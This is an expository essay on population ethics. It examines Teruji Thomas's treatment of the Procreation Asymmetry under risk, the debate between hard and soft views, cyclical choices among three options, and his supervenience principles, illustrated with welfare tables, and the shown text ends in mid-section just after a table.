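# Teruji Thomas on the Procreation Asymmetry, Risk and the Long-Term Future

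## The Asymmetry and the question Thomas asks

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many people will exist. A couple deciding whether to have a child faces such a choice, and so does a government deciding how much to spend on averting a catastrophe. One of the best-known ideas in the field, the Procreation Asymmetry (or the Asymmetry), says that we ought not to create people with bad lives but have no duty to create people with good ones. A good life has lifetime welfare above zero, which makes it worth living for the person who lives it, and a bad life has lifetime welfare below zero. Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, has tried to build the Asymmetry into a full theory of how to choose, including under risk.

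In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, a talk on the paper he was then writing, Thomas (2019) introduced the subject by asking how bad it would be if life on Earth died out within the next century, say because of a huge asteroid. About eight billion people would die. There would also be no future people, and Thomas thinks it is easy enough to tell a story in which 10¹⁶ or vastly more would otherwise have lived.

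If only total welfare counts and all these lives are about equally good, then 10¹⁶ future lives amount to 1.25 million for every person now alive. A one-in-a-million chance of securing them is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion, lives in expectation, which is more than the whole present population. Even this comparison overstates the present loss, since a person who dies in the catastrophe loses only the rest of a life. Discounting later welfare exponentially would reduce the future's share, but Thomas describes this idea as popular among economists and unpopular among philosophers, and does not pursue it. The Asymmetry offers a different way to resist the conclusion, since we may owe a great deal to whoever lives later without having any duty to ensure that there are more of them.

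### The view and its three forms

Thomas states the Asymmetry for a choice between two options whose outcomes are certain. One option keeps the status quo and creates nobody. The other creates additional people and has no effect on anyone who exists independently of the choice. If the additional people would have bad lives, we ought not to create them. If they would have good lives, we may create them or not. On this view, the missing 10¹⁶ people would lose most of their importance as a reason to prevent extinction, and the main reason would be the eight billion deaths.

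According to Frick (2014), Jan Narveson first discussed the Asymmetry in 1967 and Jeff McMahan named it in 1981. Frick's doctoral dissertation, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, defends the view and takes its title from a slogan of Narveson's.

Philosophers state the Asymmetry in terms of reasons, obligations or value, and the three versions are not equivalent. Frick prefers the version about reasons, on which there is a strong moral reason against creating a life not worth living, and no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. *The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2025) states the Asymmetry in terms of obligations, as Thomas does: creating a miserable person is wrong and failing to create a happy one is permissible, other things being equal. Consequentialists, who derive what we ought to do from the value of outcomes, tend to state it as the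 claim that a bad life makes the world worse, while a good life does not make it better.

The version about obligations is weaker than the version about reasons, at least for good lives, because it allows some reason to create happy people as long as that reason never becomes a duty. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) now accepts a moral reason to cause well-off individuals to exist and holds only that it is weaker than the reason against causing equally badly-off ones to exist. Whether someone with this view can also accept Thomas's version depends on whether an unopposed moral reason always creates a duty, which is disputed.

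The difference also affects what surveys can show. Dean Spears asked two groups, of 232 and 186 people, about a couple unsure whether to have a third child. Nearly three-quarters classed the prospect of an especially happy life as an ethical reason in favour of having the child. Only 12.5 and 15.1 percent gave the asymmetrical pattern of answers. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, objects that respondents could choose only between a reason for, a reason against and irrelevance. A couple who feared a severe illness would be reassured to hear that the child would be happy, so a respondent with this in mind would probably tick "reason in favour". Aaron adds that in Spears's other studies, which used a scale for quality of life, the share who saw a reason in favour never exceeded roughly 47 percent. It remains doubtful how many people share the Asymmetry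 about reasons. The survey also does not test Thomas's version, which denies only a duty to have the child, because Spears did not ask whether the couple had such a duty.

### Complaints and conditional reasons

The usual motivation for the Asymmetry, as Thomas presents it, concerns victims. If we knowingly create someone with a bad life, that person is our victim and has a complaint about what we did. If we decline to create someone who would have had a good life, there is no victim. In this sense, a person has a complaint against an act that makes them worse off than they could have been, or that gives them a bad life. The second condition is included because philosophers disagree about whether a bad life can be worse for someone than never existing, given that a person who never exists has no level of welfare to compare it with. Thornley points out in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life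 Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* that complaint theorists can avoid this dispute by treating a bad life that one need not have had as a ground for complaint in its own right.

This explanation has an obvious weakness. The happy child has no complaint if we don't create her, but if we do, she has something to be grateful for, and Timothy Sprigge long ago asked why gratitude should count for nothing. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, makes explicit the hidden premise that there is a moral reason to avoid complaints but none to promote gratefulness. That premise will probably seem obvious only to people who already found the Asymmetry obvious.

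Frick looks for a deeper explanation in his dissertation and in the article that grew out of it, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick 2020). Utilitarians treat well-being as something to promote, so for them it makes no deep difference whether one raises an existing person's welfare or adds a new person who has some. Frick thinks this gets the order of explanation backwards. In his view, well-being matters because people matter, so a reason to give someone well-being holds only on condition that the person exists. He compares this to promising, where I have a reason not to make a promise that I am bound to break, but no reason to make one merely because I could keep it.

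The corresponding principle for procreation, which Frick calls the Threshold Requirement, is that I have a reason to (if I create a person, make sure that the person's life is at least worth living). The reason applies to the whole conditional in brackets, so I can comply with it either by having no child or by having a child whose life is worth living. If any child I had would unavoidably be miserable, I can comply only by having no child, and Frick adds a rule of inference that turns the conditional reason into a plain reason not to create the child. If the child would be happy, I comply whether or not I have the child, so the principle gives me no reason to procreate.

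Krister Bykvist and Tim Campbell doubt that this explains anything. They first published their argument in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 4* (2021). They argue that the reason against creating a miserable child must also hold for people who heed it, and if they heed it the child never exists. A reason grounded in a particular person can therefore apply even if that person never exists, so they ask why the happiness of a merely possible child cannot supply a reason as well. Frick needs reasons to confer well-being to be conditional on existence and reasons against creating misery to be unconditional, and Bykvist and Campbell find no account of the difference. They also object that the Threshold Requirement entails neither that there is a reason to create a happy child nor that there is no such reason, and the Asymmetry about reasons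 needs the latter.

The published version, *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Bykvist and Campbell 2025), still concludes that Frick relies on a further asymmetry that he leaves unexplained, though it rates his account above earlier ones. The objection looks sound, and it resembles Sprigge's question about gratitude. Both defences seem to rest on the thought that what would be bad for possible people counts in a way that what would be good for them does not. That is awkward for anyone hoping to persuade a utilitarian, but less so for Thomas, who starts from the Asymmetry and asks what theory could include it.

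### Different people, better lives

A second problem, which Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem, constrains any such theory at least as much. In an example from Aaron's 2023 article, you can create either a person who will live thirty happy years or a different person who will have a similar first thirty years but live happily to seventy. Nearly everyone judges that you should prefer the longer life. Yet if you create the person who dies at thirty, she has no complaint, because her life is worth living and your other option would have given the extra forty years to somebody else. Total utilitarianism gives the intuitive verdict by adding up the years, but the same addition favours creating more and more happy people.

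The Asymmetry seems to add to the difficulty. Suppose it is morally indifferent whether we create a moderately happy person or no one, and likewise for a very happy person. Bykvist and Campbell ask in the Institute for Futures Studies volume whether we should then be indifferent between creating the moderately happy person and the very happy one. A defender of the Asymmetry who wants to keep the intuitive verdict that we should not be indifferent has to deny that being permitted to choose either of two options always means they are morally equal.

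Thomas distinguishes between wide and narrow views. On a wide view, we ought to create better-off people in place of different, worse-off people, even when all the lives are good. A narrow view does not require this. In his illustration, Adam stands for the present generation, and Eve, Cain and Abel are potential future people with slightly good lives. We could instead create three other people with better lives, but this would make Adam somewhat worse off. Wide views imply that we ought to do so, while narrow views imply that we ought not to, because Adam would have a complaint if we did and nobody would have one if we did not.

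This matters a great deal because Parfit argued that most of what we do eventually changes which people come to exist. An energy policy adopted now will alter who meets whom and when they conceive, and after a few generations the populations with and without the policy may have almost no members in common. A narrow view therefore weakens much of the case for making the distant future better, but does not remove all of it. If Eve, Cain and Abel were going to have bad lives, they would have complaints of their own, and these could easily outweigh Adam's.

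Necessary people are those who exist whichever of two options we choose, and contingent people are those who exist under only one of them. These labels depend on the options being compared, so someone born in 2150 is necessary if both options lead to their existence. Ben Bradley has described, without endorsing it, a theory meant to capture the Asymmetry by counting bad welfare for everyone but good welfare only for necessary people. Frick shows that this theory fails in non-identity cases. Both possible children are contingent, so the theory gives us no reason to prefer the happier one. A wide view has to give some weight to the good lives of contingent people when we choose between them, without ever implying a duty to create more people.

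### From a principle to a theory

Thomas remarks that the Asymmetry is just one principle. It applies only when all the new lives are bad or all are good, no one else gains or loses, and we know the outcome for certain. Preventing extinction meets none of these conditions. Any long future will contain some bad lives among the good ones, present people will have to pay for the precautions, and nobody knows whether the precautions will work. The principle does not even cover a couple whose child would have a 99 percent chance of a good life and a 1 percent chance of a bad one, since neither kind of life is certain.

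Extending it is harder than it looks. Campbell and Kaczmarek examine theories on which the rightness of an act depends on whether the agent actually performs it. The simplest is moral actualism, which permits an act only if no alternative would be better for the people who actually exist. They test it on the case of Wilma, who has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable unless she first undergoes a costly cure.

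| Wilma's options | Wilma's welfare | Her child's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Remain childless | 10 | no child |
| Have a child without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Take the cure and have a child | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma remains childless, she is the only actual person whose welfare is at stake, and she acts wrongly because her welfare is 10 when it could have been 12. If she has the miserable child, the child is actual too, and she acts wrongly because their total welfare is 11 when the cure would have made it 12. She can avoid wrongdoing only by creating a happy child and giving up eight units of her own welfare, which is the kind of duty that the Asymmetry was supposed to exclude. Actualism gives the right answers when the choice is between a happy child and none, but wrong ones when a third, impermissible option is added. Thornley finds similar problems in two recent complaint-based theories.

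Thomas's own objection to the existing theories, as he put it in 2019, was that none of them really addressed risk and almost none was worked out well enough to use in an economic model. He set out to develop theories that could do both. In the abstract of his 2019 working paper, he proposes "supervenience principles", which reduce any risky choice to choices without risk, and several complete theories of the Asymmetry to accompany them. He also proposes a new way of dealing with intransitivity, the possibility that we ought to choose A over B and B over C although it is false that we ought to choose A over C.

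The paper came out in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, online in November 2022 and in print the year after, with a changed emphasis. In the journal abstract of *The asymmetry, uncertainty, and the long term*, Thomas (2022) calls the Asymmetry "intuitively compelling" and offers two theories, which differ over the non-identity problem. He no longer mentions intransitivity there, and instead cites new arguments that creating good lives can justify doing harm but cannot require it. The hard versions of the Asymmetry, on which good new lives never justify harming people who exist anyway, remain in the working paper, along with extra material on choices that run in a cycle. Yet the one theory Thomas sketched in his talk was a hard one, and he described its type as probably the most popular.

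## Whether good new lives can justify harm: hard and soft views

Thomas tests theories of the Asymmetry on two small cases. Adam again stands for the present generation, and Eve, Cain and Abel for possible new people. In mixed addition, one of the new lives is slightly bad, but Adam loses nothing. In costly addition, all the new lives are good, but adding them lowers Adam's welfare by one unit.

| | Adam | Eve | Cain | Abel |
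|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add nobody | 10 | – | – | – |
| Mixed addition | 10 | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Costly addition | 9 | good | good | good |

If only complaints matter, we ought to add nobody in either case, because Abel could complain about mixed addition and Adam about costly addition, while no one could complain if Adam lives alone.

Thomas does not find this compelling. His reply borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert, who holds in *Requiring and justifying* (2003) that reasons have two separate dimensions of strength. A reason's requiring strength is its power to make an act obligatory, and its justifying strength is its power to make an otherwise impermissible act permissible. Gert was writing about rational action. A review of his book *Brute Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his central claim that a stronger justification never by itself amounts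 to a requirement.

Pummer (2024) gives a moral example in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. You can save a stranger from a falling boulder only by putting your legs in its path. The prospect of losing your legs makes it permissible to refuse, but you may also save the stranger. If the rescue would only muddy your shoes, the same kind of reason is too weak to make refusing permissible.

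Thomas suggests that good new lives work in a similar way. Eve's and Cain's happiness can't require us to create them, but it might justify an act that also creates Abel. It might also justify taking one unit from Adam. If it does, either option is permissible in costly addition, which is the soft verdict. The hard verdict is that we ought to leave Adam at 10.

The reply depends on a contested distinction between requiring and justifying weight. In *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, Berker argues that this distinction is not well founded, and that attempts to motivate it by defining the two weights in parallel ways fail. If he is right, a soft theorist needs another way to explain how happiness can affect what we may do without ever creating a duty.

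A theorist can also accept mixed addition but reject costly addition, as Thomas did in the theory he sketched in 2019. He adds up the newcomers' welfare (10 + 10 − 1 = 19 in mixed addition) and counts their existence against the act only if the total is negative. Adam's loss is not part of this total, so the newcomers' happiness cannot offset it.

The combination is consistent but odd, because it allows us to create Abel at −1 on the grounds that others will be happy, but not to leave Adam at 9 for the same reason. Thomas remarks that if good lives can justify creating bad ones, they should perhaps justify some loss to the present generation too. A hard theorist might answer that someone who could turn out to be Eve, Cain or Abel would face good odds, whereas Adam can only lose. That defence relies on the substantial assumption that a group of newcomers can be treated as a gamble taken by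 one of them.

### Greedy neutrality

A parallel dispute concerns the value of outcomes. *Should We Value Population?* (Broome, 2005) examines what Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person whose welfare falls within a wide range makes the world neither better nor worse. "Neutral" cannot mean "equally good" here. In the outcome (5, –), one person lives at welfare level 5 and a second never exists. If (5, 5) and (5, 6) were both exactly as good as (5, –), they would be equally good, although (5, 6) is better for the second person and worse for nobody.

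Broome therefore tries reading neutrality as incommensurateness, meaning that neither outcome is better but they aren't equal either. He compares this with the dilemma of Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. This reading removes the contradiction, but it makes neutrality what Broome calls "greedy", because adding a neutral life can cancel something bad.

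Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, derives this from three outcomes, (5, –), (5, 1) and (4, 4). The argument has three premises:

- **Neutrality.** Adding a good life does not make an outcome worse, so (5, 1) is not worse than (5, –).
- **Non-Antiegalitarianism.** If the same people exist in two outcomes, a perfectly equal outcome with a higher total is better, other things being equal. So (4, 4), with a total of 8, is better than (5, 1), with a total of 6.
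- **Transitivity of betterness.** If (5, –) were better than (4, 4), it would also be better than (5, 1), which Neutrality rules out.

It follows that (4, 4) is not worse than (5, –). Yet (4, 4) differs only in that the first person has lost a unit, which is bad, and a second person has a good life, which is supposed to be neutral. The conclusion contradicts what Frick calls the Decomposition Principle, that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is bad.

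For a mixed population, Mogensen adapts an argument from Tomi Francis and compares (5, –, –), (5, 1, 1) and (5, −1, 5). Neutrality implies that (5, –, –) is not better than (5, 1, 1). Mogensen then assumes that the third person's gain of 4 outweighs the second person's loss of 2, which makes (5, −1, 5) better than (5, 1, 1). The argument needs this trade-off premise because (5, −1, 5) is unequal, so Non-Antiegalitarianism doesn't apply. By transitivity, (5, –, –) is not better than (5, −1, 5). Adding a mix of good and bad lives is therefore not worse than adding nobody merely because one of the lives is bad, a result that also bears on extinction.

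The trade-off premise is easier to reject than Non-Antiegalitarianism, because the second person's loss turns a life worth living into one that is not. Someone who gives special weight to avoiding bad lives could deny that the third person's gain outweighs that loss. Mogensen needs to claim only that the premise is plausible and consistent with the Asymmetry, which is enough to show that the Asymmetry alone does not rule out every mixed addition.

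Broome instead rejects neutrality about goodness. The intuition of neutrality was attractive partly because it let us ignore population size when evaluating policies. Global warming will kill a great many people, and it will also change how many people ever live. If that change is neutral in the greedy sense, it may cancel the badness of the deaths, so global warming may not be bad. Broome thinks this is absurd and concludes that at most one welfare level can be neutral. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, maintains that the intuition, correctly interpreted, survives Broome's criticisms.

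Neutral additions can cancel benefits as well as harms. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, compares (5, –), (6, 1) and (5, 5). Neutrality implies that (5, 5) is not better than (5, –), while Non-Antiegalitarianism implies that (5, 5) is better than (6, 1). So (6, 1) cannot be better than (5, –), although it benefits the first person and adds a good life. A soft view about choice has no such consequence when (5, –) and (6, 1) are the only options. The first person has a complaint against (5, –), and the second person's happiness counts in favour of (6, 1), so nothing justifies choosing (5, –).

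Frick has replied to Broome in two ways. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he kept the intuition and denied that the intuition requires neutrality not to be greedy. In later work, which Mogensen describes, he rejects the conclusion about (4, 4) by making betterness depend on which options are available. When only the two options being compared are available, (5, –) is better than (4, 4), and (5, 1) is not worse than (5, –). But if (4, 4) is available alongside (5, –) and (5, 1), choosing (5, 1) is unjust to the second person, who could have had 4, and this injustice makes (5, 1) worse than (5, –). The premises of the original derivation therefore never all hold for a single set of options.

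Mogensen objects that the three outcomes might arise naturally, with no one choosing between them. Betterness could not then depend on a set of options, so the derivation would succeed. Frick explains that (4, 4) is worse because everyone in it is worse off than everyone in (5, –), but Mogensen notes that this is equally true when nobody has a choice. These are serious objections to a theory of value, but they matter much less to Thomas, because he asks what we ought to choose, and that question always involves a set of options.

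Broome allows that a couple might make the world better by having a child and yet have no responsibility to do so. Greedy neutrality doesn't settle the dispute between hard and soft views, since a hard theorist can grant that (4, 4) is no worse than (5, –) and still hold that choosing (4, 4) wrongs the first person. But a hard view that favours higher totals when the population is fixed is intransitive. It implies that we ought to choose (5, –) over (4, 4), and (4, 4) over (5, 1), yet may choose either (5, –) or (5, 1).

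### Answers to complaints and permitting reasons

Abelard Podgorski defends a soft view that keeps the language of complaints without using two kinds of reasons. As Thornley restates it, a person's complaint is as strong as the amount of welfare they lose. If the person has a bad life and would otherwise not exist, their complaint is as strong as the amount by which their welfare falls below zero. Someone with a good life who would otherwise not exist generates an "answer" to other people's complaints against the option in which they exist, equal in strength to their welfare.

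To compare two options, we subtract the answers from the complaints against each, stopping at zero. The option with weaker unanswered complaints defeats the other. In mixed addition, Abel's complaint has strength 1, while Eve and Cain supply answers with a total strength of 20. In costly addition, Adam's complaint also has strength 1, so three newcomers whose welfare adds up to at least 1 answer it completely. Neither option defeats the other in either case. Because answers can only cancel complaints, even a thousand more happy newcomers would not give us a duty to create anybody.

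Pummer reaches a related position by considering the happiness and suffering within a life separately. He thinks there is a requiring reason not to create a life insofar as it contains suffering, and a permitting reason to create it insofar as it contains happiness. Suppose Amy would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering. In Thomas's theory, reasons depend on overall welfare, so Amy's suffering gives no requiring reason against creating her. Pummer thinks it does, but that her sixty happy years justify acting against that reason. He counts suffering separately because this helps with the non-identity problem. If we could instead create Bobby, who would have equal happiness and no suffering, nothing would justify creating Amy.

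Pummer also thinks one person's happiness can justify another person's suffering, though less readily than happiness can justify suffering within the same life. He thinks we may create billions of very happy people even if one marginally miserable person must exist as a side effect. He suspects this holds even if the one person, Zeke, would suffer for sixty years. But he finds it implausible that any number of marginally happy people could justify Zeke's life.

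This differs from Podgorski's subtraction, on which a hundred lives at 1 fully offset the complaint of someone at −100. Pummer concentrates on effects on the people created, but if happiness can justify Zeke's sixty years of suffering, it could presumably justify a small loss to Adam. His restriction seems sensible for a soft view. Without it, enough barely good lives could justify almost any sacrifice by people who exist anyway.

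### Choices among three options

With two options, we only need to ask which defeats the other. Thomas calls choices among more than two options the thorniest problem he raises. Stijn Bruers gave an example in 2021 in *Teruji Thomas, 'The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term'*, an online discussion that Pablo (2019) opened about the working paper. The names of the options are added here.

| Option | Existing person | 1,000 possible newcomers |
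|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100 | – |
| Boost | 400 | 0 each |
| Sacrifice | −100 | 1 each |

A hard view that adds up gains and losses when the same people exist either way ranks Alone, Boost and Sacrifice in a cycle. Boost beats Alone by 300, because the existing person gains that much and the newcomers' lives are neither good nor bad. Sacrifice beats Boost by 500, because a thousand people gain 1 each while one person loses 500. But Alone beats Sacrifice by 200, because the existing person would lose 200 and the newcomers' good lives cannot justify that. On this view, we ought to reject each option in favour of another.

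Similar cycles occur in voting, where a majority can prefer A to B, a majority B to C and a majority C to A. Condorcet methods are rules for picking a winner that still apply when this happens. Thomas suggested borrowing such methods, and Bruers considered one called the beatpath method, which also counts chains of victories and gives each chain the strength of its smallest victory. Sacrifice beats Boost by 500 and Boost beats Alone by 300, so the chain from Sacrifice to Alone has strength 300. Alone beats Sacrifice only directly, by 200, so Sacrifice ranks above Alone. Sacrifice also ranks above Boost, because it beats Boost by 500 and the chain from Boost through Alone to Sacrifice has strength 200. Sacrifice therefore wins.

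Bruers points out that two other Condorcet methods, ranked pairs and minimax, give the same result. All three in effect ignore the smallest victory in the circle, which here was the one protecting the existing person from a sacrifice for the sake of new lives. A hard theorist who uses one of these methods therefore has to require the harm that the hard view was meant to forbid, merely because Boost is available. Without Boost, Alone would win. MichaelStJules, a participant who checked the arithmetic, replied that the problem arises only if Boost is practically available. That makes the problem rarer but doesn't explain why the verdict would be right when it does arise.

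As a remedy, Bruers proposed letting people decide how strongly to complain. If the existing person waives the complaint against Alone, Boost no longer beats it and Alone wins. But whether we act wrongly would then depend on how well the person predicted the result of the calculation, much as tactical voting can decide an election.

A soft view breaks the circle because Alone no longer defeats Sacrifice. If a thousand lives at 1 can justify a loss of 200, we may choose either Alone or Sacrifice when those are the only options. Sacrifice still defeats Boost and Boost still defeats Alone, so the relation remains intransitive. A rule that forbids every defeated option would leave only Sacrifice. Podgorski uses a more lenient rule, which forbids an option only if another option "covers" it, meaning that the other option defeats both it and everything it defeats. Boost covers Alone, but Sacrifice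 doesn't cover Boost, because Boost defeats Alone and Sacrifice does not. Both Boost and Sacrifice are therefore permissible.

That is better than requiring Sacrifice, but the existing person may still end up at −100. One could object that a thousand tiny gains should never outweigh a loss of 500 to one person. If so, Sacrifice would not beat Boost and the example would fail. But the circle does not need such extreme numbers. On a hard view, (6, 1) beats (5, –), (4, 4) beats (6, 1) because it is equal and has a higher total, and (5, –) beats (4, 4).

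Pummer discusses another circle, in which every life is good:

| Option | Amy | Bobby | Carley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | – |
| B | – | 100 | 50 |
| C | 50 | – | 100 |

Amy has a complaint of 50 against C when we compare it with A, Bobby has one against A when we compare it with B, and Carley has one against B when we compare it with C. If nothing offsets these complaints, every option loses to another. Pummer leaves open whether to treat the reasons against all three as equally strong, to let permitting reasons make all three permissible, or to allow whichever option suffers the smallest defeat. He reports that Podgorski, and Thomas in his published article, roughly favour making all three permissible. On Podgorski's rules, each complaint of 50 is more than answered, because someone who exists only under the option complained of always has a life at 100.

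Podgorski's covering rule has a problem in other cases. Thornley considers a choice between (Amy 100) and (Amy 0, Bobby 2). Amy has a complaint of 100 against the second option, and Bobby's good life answers only 2 of it, so we ought to choose (Amy 100). Suppose we could also choose (Bobby 1). (Amy 0, Bobby 2) defeats this new option, because Bobby would be one unit worse off in it. But neither (Amy 100) nor (Bobby 1) defeats the other, since nobody exists in both and both lives are good. So (Amy 100) no longer covers (Amy 0, Bobby 2). Adding an option in which Bobby's life is slightly worse therefore makes it permissible to take 100 units from Amy.

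Thornley thinks complaint theorists in particular should find this very hard to accept, and he seems right. The covering rule depends only on which options defeat which, not how strong the defeats are, so Bobby's one-unit complaint can offset a defeat by 98. The beatpath method uses the strength of defeats and would select (Amy 100), but this is also why it selected Sacrifice in Bruers's example.

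A wide view would also avoid Thornley's result while keeping the covering rule. It implies that we ought to create Amy with welfare 100 rather than Bobby with welfare 1, so (Amy 100) defeats both alternatives and again covers the option in which Amy's welfare falls to 0.

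## How Thomas reduces risky choices to certain ones

The disputes between hard and soft views concerned options whose results we know in advance. When we don't know the results, the standard theory of choice is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its basic slogan, which is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, we give each possible outcome a number, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and add up the products.

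The Asymmetry does not supply suitable numbers. A theory built on such numbers has to be transitive, because if A has a higher number than B, and B a higher number than C, then A has a higher number than C. No numbers can therefore reproduce the cycle that a hard view generates in Bruers's example. Even without a cycle, Broome's argument against reading "neutral" as "equally good" also applies here. If creating a child at 5 and creating the same child at 10 both had the same number as creating nobody, the theory would rank the two births equally.

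Thomas therefore sees no straightforward way to apply expected utility theory here. In his talk he considers only choices between two options, which cannot form a cycle. But a risky option has several possible outcomes, and the standard theory would still need a number for each. He instead matches each risky choice with a risk-free choice that we ought to treat in the same way. Suppose one choice is between A and B and the other is between C and D. Treating them in the same way means that if we ought to choose A, we ought to choose C, and if we ought to choose B, we ought to choose D.

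### Three ways to rearrange a choice

Thomas uses three principles to find the matching choice. In the tables below, a fair coin decides the outcome, and 10/6 means a person has welfare 10 under the first option and 6 under the second. A dash instead of a number means the person does not exist under that option.

According to Personwise Supervenience, we should treat the choice between A and B like the choice between C and D if each person's prospects, considered separately, are the same in both. This means that for every person and every x and y, each either a welfare level or non-existence, the probability that the person gets x under A and y under B equals the probability that the same person gets x under C and y under D.

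| Choice | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Adam | 10/6 | 2/5 |
| A or B | Eve | 4/7 | 8/3 |
| C or D | Adam | 2/5 | 10/6 |
| C or D | Eve | 4/7 | 8/3 |

Adam's pairs have swapped places, but Eve's have not moved. Each of them still has a 50 percent chance of each pair, so it does not matter that Adam's good luck under A now coincides with Eve's.

Thomas does not allow Adam's 10 and 2 to be swapped while the 6 and 5 stay in place, because the two halves of a pair have to move together. This restriction matters a great deal when existence is at stake. Suppose that on heads Eve exists, with welfare 10, only if we choose A, and on tails only if we choose B. Her pairs are 10/– and –/10. If we could rearrange B alone, they could become 10/10 and –/–. Each option would still give her a 50 percent chance of a life at 10, but our choice would no longer determine whether she exists,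 as it does in the original case. Keeping the pairs intact preserves the difference between necessary and contingent people.

Under Statewise Supervenience, we again ought to treat the choice between A and B like the choice between C and D if, in each state of the world and for every pair x and y, the number of people who get x under A and y under B equals the number who get x under C and y under D.

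| Choice | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Adam | 10/6 | 2/5 |
| A or B | Eve | 4/7 | 8/3 |
| C or D | Adam | 4/7 | 2/5 |
| C or D | Eve | 10/6 | 8/3 |

Here Adam and Eve swap pairs only if the coin lands heads. Either way, each of the original pairs still belongs to one person, and under the principle it doesn't matter who that is.

Scale Invariance allows us to add people whose interests exactly copy those of the people already present. In the example, Eve is in effect a clone of Adam, so adding her doesn't change what we ought to do. The same holds if we multiply the population by ten or a thousand, as long as everyone's interests are copied the same number of times.

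| Choice | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Adam | 10/6 | 2/5 |
| A or B | Eve | 10/6 | 2/5 |
| C or D | Adam | 10/6 | 2/5 |

### What the theorem does

Thomas's Supervenience Theorem states that, given these three principles, a theory's verdicts about risk-free choices completely determine its verdicts about risky ones. He illustrates this with two theories unrelated to the Asymmetry. If we ought to maximise total welfare when outcomes are certain, then under risk we ought to maximise expected total welfare. If we ought to maximise average welfare when outcomes are certain, then under risk we ought to maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people.

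This ratio differs from expected average welfare, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) show with an algebraic example in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*. For a numerical example, suppose a coin toss will create one person at welfare 0 on heads and two people at welfare 6 on tails. The average is 0 or 6, so expected average welfare is 3. Expected total welfare is half of 12, or 6, and the expected number of people is 1.5, so the ratio is 4. If we could instead create one person at 3.5 for certain, someone maximising expected average welfare would do that, while someone maximising the ratio would toss the coin.

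The ratio is 4 because the three principles turn the coin toss into a certain outcome that contains the people from both possible results, one at 0 and two at 6, whose average is 4. Thomas points out that the ratio is not the expected value of anything. His principles are therefore compatible with theories that violate expected utility theory, and he needs that compatibility for the Asymmetry.

### A risky birth

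The next example uses only Thomas's principles, though it is not his. A couple can either have no child or have a child with a 90 percent chance of welfare 10 and a 10 percent chance of welfare −50. Their choice affects nobody else. We can divide the possibilities into ten equally likely states, with the child having the bad life in one of them.

First, Scale Invariance lets us replace the one child with ten, all of whom have good lives in the same nine states and bad lives in the tenth. Personwise Supervenience then lets us move each child's bad life to a different state. Every child still has a 10 percent chance of a bad life, but now exactly one child has a bad life in each state. Finally, Statewise Supervenience lets us swap the children's lives within each state so that the same child has the bad life in every state.

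| Stage | What each child faces | What happens in each state |
|---|---|---|
| One risky birth | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −50 | the child has 10 in nine states and −50 in one |
| After Scale Invariance | the same chances | all ten have 10 in nine states and −50 in one |
| After Personwise Supervenience | the same chances | nine have 10, and a different child has −50 each time |
| After Statewise Supervenience | nine are certain of 10, one is certain of −50 | nine have 10, and the same child always has −50 |

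We ought to treat the risky birth in the same way as the certain creation of nine people at welfare level 10 and one at −50, so anyone who forbids this mixed addition must also forbid the risky birth.

The result is awkward for anyone who thinks that only complaints matter. On that view, mixed addition is wrong even if the one bad life is only slightly bad and a million others are excellent. By the same three steps, it would be wrong to have a child with about a one-in-a-million chance of a slightly bad life, at least if nobody else had an interest in the birth. A hard theorist who permits mixed addition has less difficulty. The defence was that the newcomers resemble a gamble taken by one of them. This looked like a large assumption, but the three principles now provide an argument for it.

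They also raise a problem for Pummer's suspicion that no number of marginally happy people could justify Zeke's sixty years of suffering. If he is right, it must be wrong to have a child who would almost certainly be marginally happy but who has any chance, however small, of a life like Zeke's. Pummer could accept this, since a marginally happy life offers little good to weigh against the risk, but it is a much stronger claim than his suspicion about Zeke.

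It would make no difference if the couple would conceive one child in the good states and a different child in the bad one, because Statewise Supervenience lets us swap the two in the bad state, so that the same child faces both possibilities. This avoids a difficulty for the ex ante Pareto principle, which rules out choosing an option if another gives everyone better prospects. Anna Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that this principle is not completely defined, because a person's prospects can depend on how we describe the person. For example, a lottery may give Ann a 50 percent chance of the prize but "the winner" a 100 percent chance. If we accept Statewise Supervenience, changing the description amounts to swapping people within states, so it cannot affect what we ought to do.

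### Fair chances and equal outcomes

Thomas did not have time to defend the principles in his talk. In the discussion Pablo opened, MichaelStJules suggested in November 2019 that they may be too strong for people with egalitarian or prioritarian intuitions, and raised a different concern about each principle. The first two concerns correspond to well-known examples from Peter Diamond and Roger Myerson, which McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas also discuss. The numbers and option names are illustrative.

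| Option | Ann on heads | Bob on heads | Ann on tails | Bob on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann wins | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Toss | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Shared fate | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

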